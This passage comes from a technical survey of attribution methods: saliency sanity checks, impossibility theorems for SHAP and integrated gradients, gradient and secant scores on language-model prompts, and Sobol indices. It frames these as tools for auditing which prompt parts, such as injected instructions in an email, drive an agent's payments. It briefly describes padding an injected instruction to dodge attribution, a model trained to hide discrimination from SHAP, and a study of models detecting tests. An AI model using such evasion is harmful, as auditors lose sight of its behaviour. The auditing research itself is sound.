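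The result for integrated gradients is harder to classify. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the junco was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Sarpong and Commey's table of evidence lists the method as passing, which omits the absolute-value result. Many published maps show only absolute values, and a reader could easily mistake a map from a network with randomized layers for one from a working network.

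The digit's outline survives because gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply gradients by pixel values. The background of an MNIST picture is black and has the value zero, so with a black baseline it scores zero whatever the gradients are, and only the digit can get a nonzero score. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied pictures by random numbers instead of gradients, and found that the structure of the picture dominated the result.

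### The edge detector

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness, without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most closely. They warn of confirmation bias, because the edges in a photo often coincide with the features that a person would expect a classifier to use, and that person may then accept an outline of the object as an explanation of the classifier's output.

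Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why an untrained network's saliency map can show edges. Their example network slides a 3 × 3 filter across the picture, passes each result through a ReLU unit and adds up the outputs. Each pixel away from the border affects nine of these units, and for a given filter, the slope of the sum with respect to that pixel depends only on which of the nine are active. In an evenly colored area, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the slopes are equal. At an edge, the pattern changes and the slopes change with it, even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

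So a network's architecture contains some information before any training. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found a small sign of this with deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the classifier's output changes. Maps from a completely randomized network did slightly better on these tests than maps of random noise.

### The reply of 2021

Adebayo and colleagues assumed that a trained network and a random one should have different saliency maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that this assumption fails on some tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network could reasonably do the same. Similar maps may therefore result from the dataset rather than the method. ImageNet has a milder version of the problem, since many of its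 photos show a single centered object.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones. For a whole digit, Guided Backpropagation gave this network a clearly different map from a random network's. In another, they added rectangles or circles to the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The method highlighted the right object for each network. They also placed pairs of photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the maps for two networks that hadn't learned the task highlighted both photos. The plain gradient did equally well on these tasks, so they conclude that the randomization test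 gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, so they rely on the kind of visual judgment that Adebayo and colleagues distrusted. That matters less here because they designed the right answers in advance. After these results, the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether is no longer tenable.

The original finding about ordinary photos still holds. The dataset may explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps didn't change, but an engineer couldn't have used those maps to tell a trained Inception network from a randomized one. Failing the test therefore disqualifies a method for the task on which it failed. Passing proves much less, and Yona and Greenfeld say the requirement may be too weak to separate the existing methods. Auditors want to know which of several cues a trained network uses, and rarely need to distinguish a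 trained network from a random one. The task with digits and shapes tests the use of cues much more directly.

Researchers now treat randomization as a minimum requirement. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the version of the test that starts randomizing at the output layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls those shortcomings important but still runs the test alongside other diagnostics. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and they ask every attribution study to report at least one.

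Deletion tests can't settle the ranking of methods either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined several of these tests on a small image classifier. The scores depended on implementation details that researchers rarely justify, such as whether a deleted pixel is replaced with the dataset's average color or a random one. The tests could also be unreliable for individual maps, and they didn't all measure the same thing.

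### What completeness cannot guarantee

Researchers can also choose a method by its mathematical guarantees. Tomsett and colleagues point out that this can go wrong too, because a useless map that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of the proposed axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more damaging result about the completeness axiom.

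Their question is whether an attribution can tell a user what happens when one feature changes a little. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. For such a model, the two properties leave only one possible answer:

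score of feature *j* = *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) − the average of *f*<sub>*j*</sub> over the baseline

This is why the theorem covers SHAP as well as integrated gradients. SHAP calculates Shapley values for the features of a single input and fills in absent features from a set of background examples. Its procedure looks nothing like adding up slopes along a path, but both methods are complete and linear, so with the same baseline they give identical scores for these additive models. (The proof applies to the common version of SHAP, which ignores correlations when it fills in absent features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the other version but haven't proved it.)

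The formula uses the function's value at the applicant's actual income and its average over the baseline. It contains nothing about incomes slightly above or below the actual one. Suppose we rescale income so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1, and consider three invented models:

| Model | Income's contribution to approval | Score | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climbs steadily from 0 to 0.5 and keeps climbing | 0.5 | Helps |
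| B | Climbs from 0 to 0.8 at income 0.7, then falls to 0.5 and keeps falling | 0.5 | Hurts |
| C | Falls from 0.5 to 0 at income 0.5, then climbs back to 0.5 and keeps climbing | 0 | Helps |

A and B have the same score but call for opposite advice. C has a score of zero, although income matters a great deal. Researchers do mistake a zero for "no effect" in practice. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results for patient survival.

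The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and these methods give the right answer for them.

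### No better than random guessing

Suppose a user decides whether a raise helps or hurts by looking only at the attribution. The user's decision rule has two success rates, one for models in which a raise helps and one for models in which it hurts, and each is the worst rate over all models of that kind. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "helps" 70% of the time has success rates of 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can push the total above 100%, because there is always a pair of models like A and B with the same score. The user has to treat both alike, so the success rates on those two models add up to 100%.

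This result concerns worst cases, and it doesn't mean that integrated gradients gives the wrong answer half the time on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a very simple family of one-variable models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (such as credit applications) and three of images, and compared attributions with the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The image test was harsh because it tested single pixels, while most people read saliency maps as regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some support for scoring groups of features. It proves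 that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For small enough changes to a feature, it reliably shows whether the output responds. Sarpong and Commey omit this exception when they summarize the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of desirable ones.

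How much of this applies to prompts depends on what counts as a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete inputs that take more than a few values. A prompt part that is either present or absent takes only two, so there are no intermediate values between the actual prompt and the baseline that a score could fail to reflect. If the parts don't interact, a part's score equals the effect of deleting it. If they do interact, the scores can still be misleading, as they were for the two redundant payment requests.

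### Running the model instead

The theorem limits what a user can conclude from an attribution alone. A user who can run the model can raise the income in the input slightly and observe how the output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes when the question is whether a feature matters at all near its current value. They assume that the output can't change faster than some rate *L*. If the feature moves the output by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the output can't jump there and back, so it must differ from its starting value over a whole stretch of inputs. Randomly chosen inputs will eventually land in that stretch. In the worst case, *n* runs detect the effect with probability

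1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))<sup>*n*</sup>

A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five runs together have a 92% chance. Direct evaluation works because it runs the model on the inputs the question is about. The assumption about *L* doesn't explain the difference, because the theorem still holds for SHAP and integrated gradients when the models must satisfy the same assumption.

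Testing takes many more runs when several features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does when an auditor tests every combination of prompt parts. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

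### Broken methods and wrong questions

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey traces most failures of attribution to five choices that studies leave unstated: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the range of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores backward through a network. In their view, each failure occurs when someone uses a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for.

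That describes most of the cases above well. The plain gradient is accurate for tiny changes but fails when the question is about deletion. SHAP correctly divides up the difference between an applicant and the baseline, but fails when the applicant asks about a small raise. The same point also makes a finding by Krishna and colleagues less alarming. They compared six methods on the same predictions and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but methods that measure different quantities needn't agree. Sarpong and Commey would call it a real disagreement only if the methods use the same output score, definition of features, baseline and meaning of absence, and if approximation error doesn't explain the gap.

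Guided Backpropagation fits this description less easily. Sarpong and Commey attribute its failure to its altered backward rule, and their comparison of methods shows that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Its scores therefore can't correctly measure any aspect of how the output depends on the input. Its maps can still be useful hints, since it found the espresso.

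A model's developer can also deceive an auditor deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that SHAP creates when it fills in absent features, so the resulting explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Direct evaluation would presumably have the same weakness if the auditor's edited inputs were easy to tell from real ones.

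## Gradient scores on language-model prompts

Gradient methods for text measure the slope of a model's score with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for the token before it computes anything else. An image classifier's score has a slope with respect to a pixel's brightness because brightness is a number. A token is an entry in a vocabulary list. The entries are numbered, but neighboring entries have nothing in common, so a slope along that numbering would be meaningless.

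### From an embedding to one score per token

Suppose the output score is the log-probability of a fixed response. One backward pass gives a slope for every number in every token's embedding. A 500-token prompt with 4,000 numbers per embedding has two million slopes, but the auditor wants 500 scores, one per token.

One way to score a token is the norm of its gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared slopes. The norm measures how fast the output score could change if the embedding moved in the most sensitive direction. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token supports or opposes the response. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, so it can be positive or negative. The two methods can give very different scores. If a token's embedding were just (2, 1) and its slopes were (0.3, −0.5), the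 norm would be about 0.58, but gradient times input would be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

*Matryoshka attribution* notes that gradient times input is the one-step version of integrated gradients. The full version needs a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for pictures. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) typically uses the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes inputs equally long. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses the average of all tokens in the model's reasoning. With any baseline, most of the gradients are computed at points that match no real token.

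*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applied integrated gradients to find which tokens made two Phi-3 models label a text as a test rather than real use. The output score was the difference between the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment". The researchers averaged the gradients over 50 steps and set the gradients for their own instructions to zero, so that only the text under examination received scores. An auditor who wants to compare the instructions with the rest of the prompt has to keep those gradients.

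### From tokens to parts

An audit needs one score for each whole part of the prompt, such as the system prompt or the user's request, and the rule for combining token scores can determine which part scores highest. In an invented example, the system prompt has 400 tokens, of which 210 score +0.01 and 190 score −0.01. An email has 100 tokens that each score +0.015, and the user's request has 9 tokens that each score +0.1.

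| Part | Signed sum | Sum of absolute scores | Average per token | Absolute sum ÷ √length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (400 tokens) | 0.2 | **4.0** | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| Email (100 tokens) | **1.5** | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| User's request (9 tokens) | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.1** | **0.30** |

The signed sum has the clearest meaning. If the token scores are complete, the email's sum of 1.5 is its share of the change in output from the baseline to the prompt. However, positive and negative scores can cancel. If one sentence in the system prompt raises the output score by 2.1 and another lowers it by 1.9, the sum of 0.2 hides both effects. Scoring each sentence separately would reveal them.

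Absolute scores can't cancel each other out, but their sum grows with length even when the scores are pure noise. If 400 tokens each received +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the absolute sum would be 4.0, while the signed sum would typically be about 0.2 above or below zero. The system prompt in the table seems to fit this pattern, so its scores may contain no information even though it ranks first in the absolute column.

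*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores into sentence scores. Averaging is riskier for prompt parts than for sentences, because the lengths of prompt parts can differ by a factor of 40 or more. An attacker can also pad an injected instruction with harmless filler to lower its average score without necessarily weakening its effect.

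Wang and colleagues ranked passages in models' reasoning with the compromise in the last column. They avoid signed sums because early passages often have negative totals even though the later reasoning builds on them. Dividing by the square root of the length removes only some of the bias toward longer parts. If every token had the same absolute score, a 400-token part would still score 6.7 times as high as a 9-token part.

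A part's consistency is the size of its signed sum divided by its absolute sum. It is 1 for the email and the request but 0.05 for the system prompt. An auditor can treat a value near zero as a warning that the part contains either noise or strong effects that cancel out.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Gradients can also help to analyze why a model's answer changes when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from a first-order Taylor expansion, which predicts a change from the slope at the starting point. Let *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> be the model's internal representations of two wordings at some layer, and let *g* be the gradient of the log-probability of the next token *y* at *h*<sub>0</sub>. Then

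log *p*(*y* | *h*<sub>1</sub>) − log *p*(*y* | *h*<sub>0</sub>) = *g* · (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>) + remainder

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For small changes, the remainder shrinks with the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts it to about a quarter. Liu and Chu drop the remainder and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that such a product can't be larger than the two norms multiplied together:

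|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>‖ (if the remainder is negligible)

This is a ceiling on the predicted change, and it can be far above the actual change. With *g* = (3, 4) and a difference of (0.4, −0.3), the norms are 5 and 0.5, so the ceiling is 2.5. The predicted change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, because the representation moved in a direction that doesn't affect the output. If the two directions were random in 3,000 dimensions, they would be nearly perpendicular, and the predicted change would typically be about a fiftieth of the ceiling. The actual change can also exceed the ceiling if the remainder is large.

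Liu and Chu tested 11 small models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into 12 templates, which differ in the wording around the question and its options. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the representations of two wordings grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the upper bound on the difference between the answers from rising. They conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, so the answers need not agree.

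A high upper bound allows the answers to differ but doesn't by itself explain why they do. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which they copied the internal representation of one wording into the model's run on another and let the run continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability was 2.49 before copying, or a factor of 12 in probability. Copying at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers cut the gap to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73. This shows that the distance between representations matters. It doesn't test the gradient half of the formula, because copying one prompt's internal state should make the outputs more alike whether or not the gradient matters.

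Liu and Chu also compared the ceiling with an existing measure, PromptSensiScore, which is the share of template pairs for which the model answers a question correctly with one template but not the other. A question that the model answers correctly with 6 of the 12 templates scores 36/66, or 0.55. Within each family, models with higher average ceilings tended to have higher scores. They call the correlation strong, but each family has only two or three models.

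The paper's last experiment used a regression instead of gradients. The regression predicted logits from the template and the question, and the variance was then divided between the two. The template accounted for more of the variance than the question in every model except the two smallest GPT-2 models. In a deployed product, the operator would often write the template and the user the question, so the result seems to imply that operators matter more.

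The templates' share of the variance in logits might be smaller if they all ended the same way. Some end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a much less natural next token. Logits are also a strange output score for this purpose, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A template could therefore account for much of the variance in logits without changing any answers.

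### Edits too large for a slope

Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors, but they justify dropping the remainder by saying that the two wordings are close in meaning. Their measurements show that wordings with similar meanings don't always have similar representations inside the model. In most of their comparisons, typing errors moved the representation further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least. A typo that a reader barely notices can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

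The distance over which the expansion is informative depends on how sharply the output curves, so there is no fixed cutoff. An auditor can check a particular edit by comparing the predicted change with the measured one. Deleting text also moves every later token to an earlier position, and a gradient with respect to embeddings leaves out the effect of that move.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds curvature, or how fast the slope is changing, and reports better scores than rival methods on five tests of faithfulness. But curvature is still a local measurement. In the smoothed payment agent, deleting one of the two requests lowered the probability of payment by 0.018, while the slope predicted a drop of 0.00005. Adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 0.00025, still about 70 times too small.

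*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with the chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-text token, keeping the response fixed. For each operation inside the network, it divides the change in output by the change in input. This gives the slope of a secant, a straight line between two points on a curve, whereas an ordinary gradient gives the slope of the tangent at one point. Where two changing quantities multiply each other, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. It passes these slopes backward through the network to get a signed score for each token, and the scores add up to the measured change.

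For the payment agent, masking both requests lowers the log-odds from 12 to −4 and the probability by 0.982, so the secant slope is 0.982/16 = 0.0614. Each request contributed 8 to the log-odds, so its score is 8 × 0.0614 = 0.491, the same as its Shapley value. Saturation no longer makes the two scores close to zero, and the calculation takes only two forward runs and one backward pass. But the scores describe masking everything at once, so they don't predict what happens when the auditor deletes only one request.

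Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 retrieval and reasoning problems, including "needle in a haystack" tasks that hide a few relevant sentences among distractors. These problems are closer to an auditor's than movie reviews are. On a test that deletes the highest-scoring tokens first, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, all except the three that ask for several separate items. The seven methods didn't include plain or integrated gradients, so the results don't show how much the secants improve on them.

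### Do gradients beat random tokens?

Deletion tests have a basic flaw when the text is short, because removing almost any words from a sentence damages the output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, deal with this by comparing each attribution with random choices. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alter the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with only those tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

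They repeat this for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats. In their example, a model gives "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being a positive review, and an empty input gets 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If 46 of the 50 random sets do worse, the win rate is 92%.

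A random set of tokens should beat another random set about half the time. A win rate below 50% therefore means that the tokens the attribution ranked highest preserved the prediction less well than most random sets did. Reversing the ranking would not necessarily produce a good one.

Basu and Chakraborty compared gradient and attention scores on seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets. They altered the remaining tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other examples. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random, with win rates below 50%. Fourteen of those 18 used gradient scores, which is half of the 28 gradient combinations. For one review, the gradient scores for Llama 3.1-8B selected "a" but not the adjectives that made the review positive.

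Some results were better. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, gradients won 97.2% of comparisons for the same Llama model. They also did well on long movie reviews for four of the seven models. But the results could depend on how tokens were altered. Attention scores for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI won 86.4% of comparisons when tokens were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced.

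An appendix shows that rewording the prompt alone can change the result. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate was 14.7% with the standard prompt, 24.0% with a second wording and 68.6% with a third. GPT-2's accuracy was only 31 to 34% with these prompts, about chance for three possible answers, so its outputs may have depended more on the prompt's format than on the sentences it was asked to compare. The win rate might vary less with a better model. Still, an auditor who validates gradient scores on one system prompt can't assume that they will work after the operator rewrites it.

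These experiments cut inputs off at 512 tokens and tested sets of single tokens, so they provide little evidence about whole parts of a prompt. But the comparison with random sets is easy to apply to whole parts too. An auditor who deletes the three highest-scoring sentences of a long email can also delete several random sets of three sentences and compare the effects.

### Plain gradients or integrated gradients

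In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) chose integrated gradients over plain ones because of saturation. They wanted to steer a model, that is, to change its internal state as it writes so that it avoids false or toxic answers. From 50 examples, they found the three tokens that most favored the good answer over the bad one and the three that most favored the bad one. They masked each group, recorded how the internal state changed, and used those changes to choose the steering direction.

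With Llama-3.1-8B, they compared ways of choosing the tokens:

| Tokens chosen by | Average accuracy on three benchmarks | Accuracy on FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 59.75% | 70.94% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17% | 71.13% |
| Plain gradient | 55.36% | 69.12% |
| Random choice | 52.81% | 67.29% |
| No steering | 50.08% | 68.00% |

Integrated gradients clearly outperforms the plain gradient on average. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to its given context, the lead is under two points and SmoothGrad does slightly better. The comparison also measures how well the steering worked, and tokens could be useful for steering without accurately explaining a particular reply. In a separate check by Nguyen and colleagues that tests attribution more directly, removing the most negative tokens raised the model's preference for the good answer, and removing the most positive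 ones lowered it.

Other comparisons are less favorable. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used three gradient methods to find the smallest set of reasoning steps that a model needed. All three did better than random choice. Integrated gradients found slightly smaller sets than the other two but needed substantially more computation. In an ICE appendix on BERT, an older model that classifies text, integrated gradients retained more of the prediction than plain gradients on short reviews (0.49 against 0.39) but much less on long ones (0.15 against 0.52).

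The amount of computation depends on the number of steps, and Nguyen and colleagues needed only five for their language models. An auditor can check whether five is enough by comparing the scores' total with the measured change in output. For the payment agent, averaging the slopes at five evenly spaced points along the path, ending at the full prompt, gives a total of 0.94, compared with a true rise of 0.98. If the shortfall were large, the auditor would need more steps. Even when it is small, individual scores may be wrong, because their errors can cancel in the total.

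### What one backward pass buys

Scoring a 2,000-token prompt by deleting each token in turn takes 2,001 model calls. A gradient gives a score for every token with one forward and one backward pass, roughly the work of two or three calls, and integrated gradients with five steps takes about five times that. One gradient is also enough for a long response, because the log-probabilities of the response's tokens add up to a single output score.

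The saving is much smaller if the auditor has already divided the prompt into five parts. Deleting each part in turn takes six calls, including one on the full prompt, and measures the effect directly, so there is little reason to use gradients instead. Gradients are most useful when the auditor doesn't know where to look, for example when one line in a long email or a batch of search results may contain an injected instruction. The auditor can rank the sentences by gradient, delete the top ten one at a time and then together, and base any conclusion on those deletions.

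Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much work a shortlist could save. In reasoning written by a 7-billion-parameter model, 30 to 40% of the passages accounted for 80% of the total attribution. They also checked the ranking against behavior by adding the passages back one at a time and having the model answer 32 times after each addition. The passages that their two measures picked out raised the share of correct answers more than the others.

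Ranking by gradient can leave an influential part off the shortlist, such as either of the two redundant payment requests, whose gradients were near zero. An auditor who deletes some randomly chosen sentences as well as the shortlisted ones may notice that the ranking has failed. Ranking by integrated gradients or secant slopes should also help, since both gave the two requests their full share.

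Computing gradients also takes more memory than running the model normally, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer. Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their tests on models with 7 billion or more parameters for this reason. Liang and colleagues reduce the extra memory by recomputing those results one layer at a time, so it grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

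## Sobol indices for a single prediction, and what they cost

Variance-based indices need no backward pass, so an auditor can estimate them without access to the model's weights. The first-order and total indices are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Physicists and economists had long applied them to their own models before *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) used them to explain single predictions of neural networks, mainly image classifiers.

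One picture gives one class score, which has no variance to divide up. Fel and colleagues create variance by damaging the picture at random. They lay an 11 × 11 grid over it and draw a mask, which gives each of the 121 cells a number *M* between 0 and 1:

masked cell = *M* × original cell + (1 − *M*) × baseline color

A cell with *M* = 1 stays unchanged, and a cell with *M* = 0 becomes flat black or gray. The class score varies across many masked copies of the picture, and a cell's total index is the share of that variance that involves the cell. Because every input is a masked copy of the same picture, the indices explain the prediction for that picture and don't describe how the classifier treats pictures in general.

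### Two sets of masks and their hybrids

The procedure has four steps, for *d* inputs (here, cells) and a sample size *N*:

1. Draw *N* random masks and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per input. Draw another *N* masks for a second matrix, B.
2. For each input *i*, build a hybrid matrix C<sup>(*i*)</sup> by copying A and replacing only column *i* with the same column of B.
3. Run the model once on every row of A, B and the hybrids.
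4. Compare the scores row by row.

A and B take *N* calls each, and each of the *d* hybrids takes another *N*, so the total is *N*(*d* + 2). Fel and colleagues used *N* = 32 and *d* = 121, so one picture took 32 × 123 = 3,936 calls.

The comparison in the last step uses the Jansen estimator. If V is the variance of the scores for A, then

total index of *i* ≈ [1/(2*N*) × the sum over rows of (score for A − score for C<sup>(*i*)</sup>)<sup>2</sup>] / V

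first-order index of *i* ≈ [V − 1/(2*N*) × the sum over rows of (score for B − score for C<sup>(*i*)</sup>)<sup>2</sup>] / V

The formulas work because the squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is, on average, twice its variance. A row of A and the same row of C<sup>(*i*)</sup> share every input except *i*, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that remains when every other input is known. This is the numerator of the total index. A row of B and the same row of C<sup>(*i*)</sup> share only input *i*, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that remains when only *i* is known. Subtracting that from V leaves the variance that *i* explains on its own.

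Suppose that, for the strict payment agent, a row of A has no ban, no request from the user and an injected line, while the same row of B has no injected line. The hybrid for the injected line then has none of the three. The agent pays on the row of A but not on the hybrid, so this row contributes 1 to the sum. Redrawing the injected line changes it in half of all rows, and the payment depends on it in a quarter of contexts, so one row in eight contributes. Half of 1/8 is 1/16, and dividing by the variance of 15/64 gives 0.267, which matches the exact value from the full table.

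With 32 rows, about four should contribute, but two or six wouldn't be surprising, which would give estimates of about 0.13 or 0.40. With 1,000 rows, the estimate would usually fall between 0.22 and 0.31. The index is harder to estimate for rare events. If injections occur in 1 prompt in 100, there is an 85% chance that none of the 32 rows contributes, in which case the auditor would report an index of exactly zero for an injection that works.

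Fel and colleagues reduce this noise somewhat by drawing masks from a sequence designed to cover the possibilities more evenly than random numbers do. A better formula would probably help little. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) places Jansen's estimator among the most robust and describes the best estimators as already highly optimized.

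### Accuracy and running time on images

Fel and colleagues judged the results with a deletion test, graying out the highest-scoring parts first, on 2,000 ImageNet photos and four classifiers. Lower numbers are better, because they mean that the class score fell faster:

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol total index | **0.121** | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
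| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | **0.095** | **0.091** | **0.093** |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Masking one region at a time | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |

The Sobol index narrowly beat integrated gradients on ResNet50V2 and lost to it on the other three networks. This is still a good result for a method that uses only the model's output. The Sobol index also beat RISE, an earlier output-only method that averages thousands of random on/off masks. Masking one region at a time did worse than deleting pixels in random order. Combinations of regions evidently matter in photos, and the first-order index, which leaves them out, did poorly on ResNet50V2, with a score of 0.170.

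A Sobol explanation took 6.4 seconds on ResNet50, a close relative of that network, compared with 0.03 seconds for a plain gradient and 13.2 seconds for RISE. The timings don't include integrated gradients, but 50 gradients at 0.03 seconds each would take about 1.5 seconds. So an auditor who has the weights can match or beat the Sobol score on these tests in less time.

To see how many calls the method needs, Fel and colleagues compared short runs with a run of 10,000 calls, using EfficientNet and a 7 × 7 grid. The map's rank correlation with the long run's map was 0.8 after 1,000 calls and 0.97 after 7,000. The corresponding correlations for RISE, measured against its own long run, were 0.65 and 0.73. These figures measure stability rather than accuracy, since a method could converge quickly to a wrong map.

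The deletion scores leveled off sooner. On ResNet50V2 with the larger grid, the score was 0.151 with 492 calls (*N* = 4) and 0.121 with 2,460 calls, the same as with the full 3,936.

### Removing words from movie reviews

Words can't fade the way pixels can, so for text Fel and colleagues rounded the masks, keeping a word if its number was above 0.5 and removing it otherwise. They explained the predictions of two sentiment classifiers on 1,000 texts from the IMDB movie reviews, then deleted up to 20 words from each in order of importance. One classifier was BERT and the other an LSTM, an older type of network. Lower is again better:

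| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | **0.531** | **0.440** |
| Signed Sobol total index | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol total index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Four gradient methods | 0.682–0.689 | 0.529–0.541 |

Both Sobol versions beat all the gradient methods, but the simplest method did best, although it had done badly on photos. The signed version multiplies a word's total index by +1 if removing that word alone lowers the score, and by −1 if removing it raises the score. The sign probably helps because variance doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score. In a positive review, "boring" may have a large total index, but deleting it makes the prediction more positive.

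Fel and colleagues attribute the method's worse score to the masks. Rounding at 0.5 removes half the words on average, so the words that decide the sentiment are often missing when the method measures the effect of another word. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, so that the masks removed about one word in twenty, the score on BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as the score from removing one word at a time.

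With light masking, the total index ranks words almost as the size of their leave-one-out scores would, because it averages each word's squared effect over many contexts, nearly all of which are close to the full text. The extra calls therefore add very little information. With 32 rows, the index takes 6,464 calls for a 200-word review, while removing each word in turn takes 201.

Light masking also makes redundancy hard to find. Masks that remove half the parts remove both copies of a repeated instruction in a quarter of prompts, but masks that remove 5% remove both in only one prompt in 400. Heavy masking seems better for finding backups and combinations, and light masking for explaining the prompt as it stands. Fel and colleagues expected their method to be more useful on language tasks that are harder than movie reviews and involve more interaction between words, but they didn't test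 it on any.

### The number of calls for a prompt

With *N* = 1,000, a prompt divided into three parts needs 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 calls. Scoring 200 sentences separately needs 1,000 × 202 = 202,000 calls.

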